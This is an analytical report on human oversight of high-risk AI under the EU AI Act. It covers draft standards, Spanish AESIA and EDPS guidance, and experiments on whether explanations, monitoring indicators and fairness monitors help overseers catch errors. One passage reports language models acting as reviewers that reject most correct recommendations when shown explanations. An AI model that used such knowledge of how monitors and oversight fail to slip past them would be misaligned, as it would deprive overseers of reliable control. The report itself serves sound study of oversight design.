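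It is less certain that the employer's staff could read the log. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft states that logs "can be" human-interpretable, and that entries "should" be recorded in a way that ensures interpretability. A provider could therefore keep a log that only engineers understand without violating either provision. The sample uses "observability" only in its software engineering sense.

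### Guidance on human oversight in ISO/IEC 42105

The other international document, ISO/IEC 42105, would offer guidance rather than requirements. According to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it concerns "human control and monitoring of AI systems, which is referred to as human oversight". This scope statement makes monitoring central to oversight and doesn't mention explanations, but it is short, and the full text may cover them.

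ISO/IEC 42105 extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an existing specification on the controllability of AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 takes several terms from the same specification, including "transfer of control", the handover of a system from one controller to another. An AI Standards Hub entry on controllability recommends identifying the key points when someone observes a system's state and when control should be transferred. This is close to what human-factors researchers mean by observability, if the observer is a person who can make sense of what they see.

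Providers shouldn't expect legal protection from following ISO/IEC 42105. ETUC lists it with other international work, separately from the drafts that support the AI Act. An authority or court might still consult it as evidence of good practice.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Many of these choices involve more than engineering. In the CV example, a longer reaction timeframe means that more carers miss a recommendation, and technical expertise cannot determine how many such misses are acceptable. The European Ombudsman's September 2025 announcement, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, similarly noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights.

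The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity". Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, but they do not draft the standards. The Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the standards before citing them, but said it had no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal objectives. It said industry's role was central because companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards.

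The Commission also denied that the public has a right to see the preparatory documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only after its citation, and that releasing earlier material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

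In one of its weaker answers, the Commission cited a survey to show that industry doesn't dominate the committee. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But only 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and ETUC cautions that the results may not be representative. "Independents" might also include the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to identify.

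The Commission also pointed out that any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry. BSI, the British standards body, has an option to read and comment on Part 3, and its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* shows four comments. However, in slides from a January seminar published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC noted that national bodies hold the votes and that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 bodies. It described its own right to give an opinion as "nice to have", but with "limited teeth".

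The Commission examined all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. For the final review, it will use a checklist that calls for clear requirements and reproducible tests. The checklist also says that requirements should address a product's design and properties rather than an economic operator's competence or resources. This helps explain what the standards can do for overseers. A requirement that the CV system alert someone before rejections go out fits the checklist easily, but a requirement that the employer have enough recruiters to answer the alerts does not.

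The Commission can refuse to cite an inadequate standard and may then consider writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to write any, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delays.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the standards undergo meaningful review before approval, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). For now, the public's clearest right of access begins when a standard is cited. By then, someone who thinks Part 3 allows too slow a reaction would have to persuade a national government or the European Parliament to lodge a formal objection.

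## How have authorities and companies interpreted the duties?

Providers that can't wait for the standards have to work from official guidance, and some of the most detailed comes from Spain. Its AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published two introductory and thirteen technical guides, all non-binding, and a set of checklists. They were developed from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial involving twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies.

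The guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) matches each paragraph of Article 14 to practical measures. Its two main examples, both invented, are a system that awards financial aid to families and one that calculates insulin pump doses. The guide, dated 10 December 2025, predates the July 2026 amendments, but these did not change the requirements of Article 14.

### Spain's reading of Article 14

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Measures AESIA lists | What the overseer gets |
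|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and monitor it | The transparency guide's measures on capabilities and limitations | Mainly a description of expected behaviour |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A "forced error" mode and training | Practice at spotting mistakes |
| (c) Interpret the output | Detail from the general to the particular, adapted language, counterfactuals | Explanations |
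| (d) and (e) Override or stop the system | A procedure for human intervention and a way to switch the system off | Authority and controls |

AESIA's commentary on point (a) covers understanding the system but not monitoring it. For practical measures, it refers to the section of AESIA's transparency guide on Article 13(3)(b), which deals with what a provider writes in the instructions for use. A provider that read no further might conclude that good instructions satisfy the Act's main requirement to let people monitor a system.

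AESIA's *Transparency guideline* recommends choosing metrics for the data, the model and the results, and monitoring them while the system runs. The provider should set minimum values below which the system is retrained or stopped. The guideline makes the deployer responsible for monitoring the metrics, using tools from the provider.

For point (c), AESIA wants explanations at three levels. An official who awards aid should be able to see the general criteria, the decisions on groups of similar families, and the reasons for one family's result. The group level lies somewhere between an output explanation and monitoring. It covers many outputs, but it compares similar cases, whereas a trend chart would compare one month with the next.

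In one of AESIA's examples, officials notice that the system has proposed an amount for one family that is out of line with what similar families received in the past, and they ask the provider to investigate. An explanation of that family's award might have looked reasonable on its own. However, comparing similar cases can miss a fault that affects a whole group equally. The carers in the recruitment example would look consistent with one another, so the employer would have to compare them with other applicants or with earlier weeks to see the problem.

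AESIA also recommends counterfactuals for overseers, although it considers them especially relevant to the people affected. In its example, a family whose application was refused learns that it might have qualified if it had listed a dependent relative. This could also help the official, because it points to missing data. A counterfactual about the family's income would probably be much less useful for judging whether the refusal was right.

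AESIA goes beyond the Act in its advice on choosing a model. It advises providers to use the simplest model that meets their objectives, and for both of its examples, family aid and an insulin pump, it picks decision trees and linear regression and rules out neural networks. This is a design preference, since the Act doesn't ban black-box systems, as Panigutti and colleagues concluded. AESIA argues that extra accuracy might not matter much where outcomes are highly uncertain, as with family aid. That argument is weak for the insulin pump, because a patient would presumably care a great deal about a more accurate dose.

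### Where monitoring appears in the Spanish guides

Under Article 14(1), AESIA asks the provider for an interface through which technical and non-technical staff can supervise the system while it is in use. The managers of the aid programme, for example, would see whether the system follows the aid policy, how well it predicts which families fall into hardship, whether similar families receive similar results, and the details of each decision. The interface would therefore combine monitoring with explanation. AESIA remarks that such interfaces are common for traditional software but "usually in the embryonic phase" for AI, because organisations have only recently begun to use AI.

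AESIA's *Post market monitoring guideline* gives the technical detail. Besides the indicator tracking and automatic alerts mentioned earlier, the provider should supply an interface that shows the indicators in real time. Alerts should reach supervisors through more than one channel. The system should also report periodically that all is well, which is a sensible precaution because a lack of alerts can also mean that the alert system has failed.

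AESIA defines an indicator as a piece of data with a scale and a known consequence. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator only when someone adds an acceptable range, which AESIA puts at 70 to 99, and decides what should happen outside it, in this case a closer look at the patient. The definition is useful, but the range is a poor choice for an insulin pump. Doctors commonly aim for about 80 to 130 before meals in adults with diabetes, so an alarm set to AESIA's range would go off for many patients who are doing well.

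The guide lists 27 sample indicators. Only eight concern the AI model itself, and the others cover infrastructure, user activity and security. Four of those eight measure how often the model is right, and AESIA acknowledges that providers often can't calculate them in real time. For example, nobody knows on the day of a promotion whether it was a mistake. The other four are the number of predictions, the time each one takes, the length of the queue and changes in the input data.

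These indicators would catch a crash more easily than an unfair pattern. In AESIA's example of an alert, an insulin pump system that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. In the carers' case, the number and speed of recommendations would have stayed normal. The box for explaining career breaks had disappeared from the form, so the indicator for input data could have caught the fault, but only if the provider had decided to track that box.

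AESIA presents most of the list as a minimum and tells providers to add indicators based on their own risk assessment. AESIA's *Records guide* suggests an indicator that would suit the carers' case better. Its sample log for a promotion system includes alerts about discriminatory patterns, such as frequent promotions of people of one gender or ethnicity. These alerts are similar to the weekly count of recommendations described earlier, but the monitoring guide's list of indicators doesn't include them.

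The list of user activity has a similar gap. It includes logins, requests per user and the time between interactions, but not how often people overrule the system. Under the oversight guide, however, the system should record both its proposed action and the one the responsible person finally took. An employer could calculate its override rate from those two entries even if nobody had set up an indicator for it.

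For accuracy, AESIA relies on periodic tests. It advises providers to keep a history of the results because a system can get worse while still passing a fixed threshold. For example, successive scores of 99.8, 99.6 and 99.2 per cent are falling but all exceed a minimum of 98 per cent. AESIA also suggests a control sample, in which the personnel department assesses some employees without the system and compares its decisions with the model's. This partly solves the problem that an employer rarely learns how rejected people would have performed. But the comparison measures agreement with the personnel department, so it would miss any bias that the department and the model share.

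Overseers also have to understand the figures they receive, and one of AESIA's own examples could mislead them. AESIA suggests telling managers that "96% accuracy" means the system was right about 96 of every 100 employees it recommended for promotion. Elsewhere in the same guide, accuracy means the share of all predictions that are correct. If a system assesses 1,000 employees, recommends 50 and is wrong about 40 of those 50 but nobody else, it is 96 per cent accurate even though only ten of its recommendations are right. A manager who relied on the suggested explanation would trust those recommendations far too much. The error may come from translation, since Spanish often uses *precisión* for both measures.

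The Act leaves open how often a system should be monitored. AESIA helps with this in its monitoring guide, which tells providers to document each monitoring task along with its purpose, its frequency and the person responsible. AESIA doesn't set the frequency, but the provider must at least choose one and be ready to defend it, so an instruction like "Users should monitor performance regularly" would no longer be enough.

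The guides are less reliable on what the deployer must do. According to the monitoring guide, deployers mainly report incidents and abnormal behaviour to the provider, and make changes and suspend the system if they can't reach the provider. But under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to suspect a risk must suspend use whether or not it can reach the provider. The records guide associates Article 26(5) with identifying serious incidents, although the article requires deployers to monitor the system's operation in general. An employer that followed these passages literally could suspend a system too late or monitor it too narrowly.

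### Should a person approve every decision?

AESIA distinguishes three levels of human involvement. "Human in command", which always applies, means people keep ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions. With a human in the loop, a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases. It advises against relying on later reversal because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo.

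This is almost the opposite of Baum and Laux's view that oversight under Article 14 should be on the loop. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Baum and Laux also count a veto before the decision takes effect as on the loop. AESIA uses the term only for intervention after the event, so its objection about irreversible harm doesn't apply to such a veto. They also disagree about whether approving every output is effective oversight. AESIA expects it to provide protection, while Baum and Laux doubt that routine approval amounts to oversight.

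AESIA's recommendation also requires many staff. An aid office that receives 1,500 applications a week and spends ten minutes on each needs 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time officials. With two officials, each application gets about three minutes. The office would still formally have human oversight, but the officials would have little time to disagree with the system.

The insulin pump example shows the limits of the approach more clearly. In the oversight guide, a doctor validates each dose before the patient refills the pump. The pump in the monitoring guide makes 45 predictions a minute. These examples are only illustrations, and not every prediction need be a dose, but no doctor could approve outputs at that speed. A pump that adjusted insulin continuously would need limits set in advance by a doctor, alarms and regular review. That arrangement is closer to what Baum and Laux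 describe.

AESIA considers it the deployer's job to choose the level and the provider's job to build whatever that level requires. Either level requires a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The plan is easy to overlook, but hospital staff who can't calculate doses without the system will hesitate to press the stop button.

### What other authorities ask for

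The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) pays more attention to the people who oversee the systems. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns against using it as a formal test of compliance. The checklist builds on the 2025 paper in which the EDPS discussed the Boeing 737 MAX. In that paper, the EDPS asked for explainable decisions and a clear interface, according to *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

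Three of the checklist's roughly forty items fall under explainability. The organisation should be able to trace decisions to their grounds, show a confidence score beside each output, and give users plain-language summaries of either the system's logic or the reasoning behind each decision under review. An organisation could therefore meet the third item by summarising the system's logic, without explaining any individual output.

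A larger part of the checklist covers whether overseers can do their job and whether anyone measures how well they do it. The EDPS suggests tracking how many errors they detect and how often they override the system. It also suggests capping their workload per shift and giving them the authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic problem. The organisation should also periodically test how well they decide without the system's help. This test addresses a problem like that of the intensive care clinician who has learned to judge danger by the warning system's criteria.

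An override rate is hard to interpret alone. If officers overrule one recommendation in a hundred, the system may be very good or the officers may be paying too little attention. On high rates, the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem, and that the organisation shouldn't put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

Some items on the checklist might work against each other. It calls for a formal way to resolve disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system, including escalation to senior management where necessary. This could protect people from an officer's arbitrary decisions. But an officer who has to justify each disagreement to a manager has reason to accept the system's output instead. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong output, and the system in the recruitment example might have done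 so when it rejected carers.

The EDPS also proposes sampling decision logs, for example 10 per cent of them. Sampling makes sense for questions that require someone to read the file, such as whether the stated reasons support the decision, but it is a poor way to find a shift in numbers. For the large employer in the earlier example, a tenth of the logs would contain only about 20 carers a week, no more than the small employer had. Software can count every carer at almost no extra cost, while people read the sample.

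AESIA and the EDPS also differ in how they treat failure. In its comments on automation bias, AESIA stresses that the people who interact with the system have final responsibility for a prediction or decision. The EDPS tells organisations to look for root causes after a failure and avoid scapegoating. The EDPS approach should produce better monitoring, because overseers who expect to be blamed for every error they miss have little reason to report those errors.

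Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, concentrates on the organisation that uses the system. Its *Logging and incident management* treats timely detection as the basis for managing deviations and learning from them. A hospital that detects a deviation might ask the supplier for an update, change its own workflow or training, or replace the system. This gives the deployer a broader role than it has in AESIA's monitoring guide, where it mostly passes problems on to the provider. The Norwegian approach also allows for problems caused by how staff use a system that works as designed.

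Another reason for data protection authorities to examine human involvement is that its quality helps determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, equates a decision "based solely on automated processing" with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. A bank whose officers really assess each application may therefore fall outside Article 22.

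### The Commission's draft guidelines

A bank can't escape the AI Act's high-risk rules in the same way, because human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Data Protection Report's legal analysis *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the wording: a provider can't classify a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

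A system with a listed use may fall outside the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. How people work with the system can help the provider show that one of these exceptions applies, although the Commission wants to interpret them narrowly. Software that corrects the spelling in an official's finished decision might qualify, but software that recommends the decision would have much more difficulty, even if the official makes the final choice.

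Under the draft, adding a person to approve outputs does not take a system out of the high-risk class. If it did, some providers would add a nominal approver and skip the instructions, logs and interface that would let that person find mistakes.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A company that advertises a general-purpose assistant as a tool for ranking CVs would therefore have to design it for human oversight in recruitment. An employer that gives a system a high-risk purpose it didn't have before can become its provider and take on the design duties.

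These guidelines deal only with classification, so they don't settle how an overseer should monitor a system or whether outputs need reasons. The Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The consultation on the classification draft was open until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. AESIA expects its guides to serve as a basis for the Commission's own, so the Spanish approach may influence the further guidelines. If so, the passages on the deployer's duties would be worth correcting first.

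### From checklists to tests of the overseer

A company that has followed all this advice still needs to check whether its oversight works. Checklists take the least effort. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* describes one for each of twelve requirements, including human oversight, transparency, records and post-market monitoring. A company uses them to measure its progress and then draws up a plan for closing the gaps. AESIA reports that it tested the checklists successfully in the sandbox, which suggests that companies could use them to diagnose gaps but is weaker evidence that anyone became better at finding errors.

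Checklists are good for finding missing safeguards but much worse for assessing the quality of existing ones. If an aid office has no stop procedure or has not trained its officials, a checklist will show this in an afternoon. But the office could truthfully tick "Override buttons are easily accessible" even if nobody had ever dared to press one.

Judging quality requires an empirical test, and AESIA's forced error mode is one that takes relatively little effort. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one.

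The EDPS would go a little further and regularly introduce simulated anomalies, as long as they don't affect individuals or impair the overseers' work. The organisation would record how accurately and quickly people respond. Knowing how many errors it planted makes the override rate easier to interpret. If an aid office hides 20 wrong recommendations among a month's training cases and its officials catch 12, they have found 60 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

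The choice of planted errors determines what the test can measure. Both of AESIA's examples, the wrong dose and an aid payment that doesn't match a family's needs, involve an error that a careful person can find in a single file. An official could catch every such error without noticing that the system had begun to refuse more single parents. To test monitoring, a provider would have to plant a pattern across many files. It could replay three months of old applications, lower the approval rate for one group from the seventh week, and see when the officials notice and whether they stop the system.

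Such a replay would also test the interface. If officials who see only individual files never detect the change, and officials with a weekly chart detect it in the ninth week, the provider learns something about what Article 14(4)(a) requires for its product. The replay would take more work than a checklist but much less than a large experiment, because the provider can reuse old data and needs only a few days of the officials' time. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, but a test limited to single wrong outputs would not cover the monitoring half of point (a).

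### What companies are doing

Most of this is advice, and there is much less evidence of what companies do with it. The insulin pump, the aid system and the promotion system are teaching examples, and AESIA states that they don't describe real experiences. The EDPS checklist lists features that good oversight could have but doesn't report how many EU institutions have them, so neither the examples nor the checklist is evidence of normal practice.

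AESIA's remark that monitoring interfaces are usually at an embryonic stage is the most direct observation in the guides. It deserves some weight because AESIA developed its guidance with companies that were trying to meet the requirements. But AESIA gives no figures and names no systems, and the remark dates from December 2025. The twelve systems in the regulator's trial are also unlikely to be typical. Companies that volunteer for such a trial are probably better prepared than others, so monitoring interfaces at other companies may be even less developed.

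The sandbox may also have encouraged paperwork. AESIA's oversight guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could help a company demonstrate compliance. Providers would write 20 of them, deployers 11, and the two would share responsibility for one. Eight are manuals for using the monitoring interface. All 32 describe requirements, mechanisms or procedures, and none records what overseers did, such as how many forced errors they caught or how long they took to respond to an alert.

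Companies have understandable reasons for producing documents before monitoring results. A provider has to prepare technical documentation before it sells a system, when there is no operation to monitor. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so companies can finish a manual now and leave the weekly checks for later. Documents are also easier for an authority to request and inspect. A company with a new product may reasonably have written procedures but no monitoring results.

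That excuse is weaker for systems already in use. Banks have scored borrowers for decades, and an employer that uses a system to screen CVs can already count its recommendations. Such organisations could report how often their staff overrule the system, how many alerts they receive and how quickly someone responds. Without such figures from ordinary companies, it seems most likely that preparation focuses more on documents, that explanations of outputs are the best-developed aid for individual decisions, and that live monitoring is still immature. The evidence for this ranking is thin, and it comes more from what regulators ask companies to write than from observation of overseers at work.

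## Do explanations or monitoring help people catch errors?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that people who see the right information will notice a system's errors and correct them. Researchers have often tested this in experiments on explanations, usually by giving people advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it. For monitoring, they have mostly tested the software that raises alerts, and much less often the people who have to respond.

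### Noticing errors or just rejecting more

A loan officer who rejects every recommendation will catch all the wrong ones without having noticed anything, so a count of caught errors doesn't show how well an overseer recognises them. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by measuring sensitivity separately from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the person rejects outputs in general, and researchers measure it with a number called the criterion.

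Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. An overseer with a high c is reluctant to reject outputs, whether right or wrong.

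Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A new screen could change the officer's behaviour in several ways:

| The officer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 900) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new screen | 50 | 90 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Becomes more suspicious | 67 | 180 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 78.7% |
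| Becomes more trusting | 32 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 89.6% |
| Becomes better at noticing errors | 67 | 90 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 87.7% |

The more suspicious officer catches 17 more errors than before but also rejects 90 more correct recommendations. The more trusting officer misses 68 errors, up from 50, but still decides the most cases correctly because most recommendations were correct. A provider that judged its explanations by overall accuracy would therefore choose the screen with which officers miss the most errors.

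These calculations require someone to know which outputs were wrong. In hiring, as in the earlier recruitment example, there may be no agreed answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier add that the accepted answer can change over time. Most experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with a known answer, such as word puzzles. This makes the results clearer, but the tasks are less like an overseer's job.

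### Explanations often make people accept more

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known early result, from Bansal and colleagues (2021), as showing that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The more trusting officer in the table illustrates this effect. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

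Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. People working with AI also did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI was better than the person, and did better when it wasn't.

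If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a system 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the combination counts as a loss because it is less accurate than the system alone, even though the person has improved by 15 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but a loss relative to a better model can still be an improvement on what came before. The finding still matters for oversight, because a bank that adds an officer to a good system may end up with more mistakes than the system would have made alone.

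Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows how explanations can raise accuracy without helping people catch errors. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

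Participants accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct advice with explanations and 69.9 per cent without them. In both cases, they overrode only about 38 to 40 per cent of the wrong advice. The formulas above give a sensitivity of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for these rates, far below the imaginary loan officer's 1.28. Participants' decisions were still more accurate with explanations, probably because they accepted more advice and three-quarters of it was right.

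The separate assessments had a similar effect. Participants treated agreement between the photographs and specifications as a reason to follow the advice, and conflict didn't change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be wrong in either case. They had expected conflicts to prompt closer checks, and now suggest showing the assessments only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

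*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often AI advice persuaded people to change their answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, 76.7 per cent switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong. This suggests that the explanations barely helped these readers tell good advice from bad, though figures for one subgroup are less certain than a result for the whole sample.

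Benk and Miller looked for changes that accuracy scores would not show. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI's output was right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no help, and another received a recommendation. A third received a recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. A fourth received a recommendation and could explore other interpretations. A fifth explored the evidence without a recommendation.

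Overall accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. A lower criterion means that people accepted a theme as present on weaker evidence. Compared with people who had no help, the criterion fell by 0.19 with a recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who had no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but didn't protect against the shift in criterion.

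The experiment didn't measure whether people caught the AI's mistakes, but it shows that an interface can change who is harmed by errors while leaving the number of errors about the same. If bank officers began to need less evidence before calling an applicant a bad risk, they might make as many mistakes as before, but more of those mistakes would harm people who would have repaid.

When the overseer is an AI model, explanations can instead make it reject more correct outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models saw either no explanation of how an assistant had reached each recommendation or one of three increasingly thorough explanations. They caught more than 99 per cent of the errors in every case, because they could always see a customer review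 that exposed the error. But the most susceptible model rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations when it saw no explanation and 96 per cent when it saw the most thorough one. The two strongest models barely changed. These results are a good reason to count false alarms in any test of an explanation, although they aren't evidence about people.

### When explanations have helped

In some experiments, explanations have helped people reject wrong outputs. These explanations all seem to let the reader check something. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments found that explanations prevent people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting the AI. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than the presence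 of an explanation did.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers, and more appropriately on its correct ones, when the answers came with sources. It also found that inconsistencies in an explanation served as a warning. If a provider's explanation tool removes contradictions, the explanations will read better but may hide a sign that something is wrong.

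Other positive results depend on the type of explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. Mishra and colleagues mention an earlier study in which showing the importance of each factor led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at overriding incorrect advice. This improved their sensitivity, but they caught no more errors than before. Researchers have also reduced over-reliance by requiring people to make some effort before accepting the advice, though this made the work slower and harder.

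These conditions fit the earlier examples. A loan officer can check "no current employment" against recent payslips, but a recruiter who checks whether a carer was out of work for eleven months will only confirm that they were.

Whether explanations help also depends on how much time reviewers have. An officer with three minutes per file might check a payslip but is unlikely to follow up four sources. A provider could improve its explanations and get no benefit if the bank doubled the officer's workload at the same time.

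### Professionals overseeing a biased system

Most of these experiments used members of the public, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested people who hire and lend for a living. In its experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of an experimental currency, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

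The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men and Germans. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants twelve times. The researchers paid the professionals more the better their chosen applicants did. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 used a fair system and 477 used a generic one.

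Users could see the generic system's bias on the screen. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, explains that they used LIME to grade each characteristic. A man might have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers had also told users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Few overseers at a real company would get such a clear warning.

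The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, but neither very closely. They chose the applicant with the strongest recommendation only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Departing from the recommendations also cost them money. Human-resources staff with the generic system picked applicants who completed 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for applicants picked by colleagues without AI. If the staff with the system had followed every recommendation, the average would have been 64.8. Bankers with the generic system got back 109.8 units per loan and could have got back 119.8.

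Although the influence was weak, it changed who got chosen, and the professionals picked fewer Italians with the generic system. The two publications describe the effect on gender differently. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. The earlier paper reports that the generic system turned this into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds that both systems reduced the bias against men, and that male professionals who used the generic system showed a bias against women.

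The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who had an AI system also saw its grades. It does show that professionals may not correct for a discriminatory factor even when it is displayed with a warning. Users of the two systems rated them as equally fair, and those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed its advice than other users. This is a problem for any company that plans to rely on overseers' own reports to meet the duty on awareness of automation bias.

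The setting was artificial, and some participants questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The 13 professionals interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

That last complaint is about monitoring, since each professional saw twelve separate pairs and no running count of the men, women, Italians and Germans they had chosen. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of the work, recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. A fourth group with a running count would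 have shown whether professionals change course when they can see a pattern in their own choices.

### Automatic checks that alert a person

Software can help people notice errors. *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. Its example is an imaginary university that uses AI to score PhD applicants. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score.

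Someone first has to define a "fairness contract", which sets out how to measure the differences between two applicants and between their scores, and how large a difference in scores is acceptable for a given difference between applicants. In symbols, dOut(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dIn(i, i′)), where P(i) is the score of applicant i, dIn measures the difference between applicants, dOut measures the difference between scores, and f gives the limit. For each real applicant, the monitor generates artificial ones, runs them through the system and searches for the comparison that comes closest to breaking the limit or exceeds it by the most.

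It then reports a fairness score, which is the limit minus the actual difference, divided by the limit. Suppose a real applicant and an artificial one differ only in their universities, which are next to each other in a ranking, and the contract sets a limit of 5 points on the difference between their scores. If the real applicant gets 48 and the artificial one gets 63, the difference is 15 and the fairness score is (5 − 15) / 5, or −2. A negative score means the system has broken the contract.

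In the example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants, so Unica only has to judge those three instead of searching all the files. One of them, Alexa, has a low score, but an artificial applicant from the university ranked one place below hers would have passed. Unica finds out that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike at the other university, and suspects racial discrimination.

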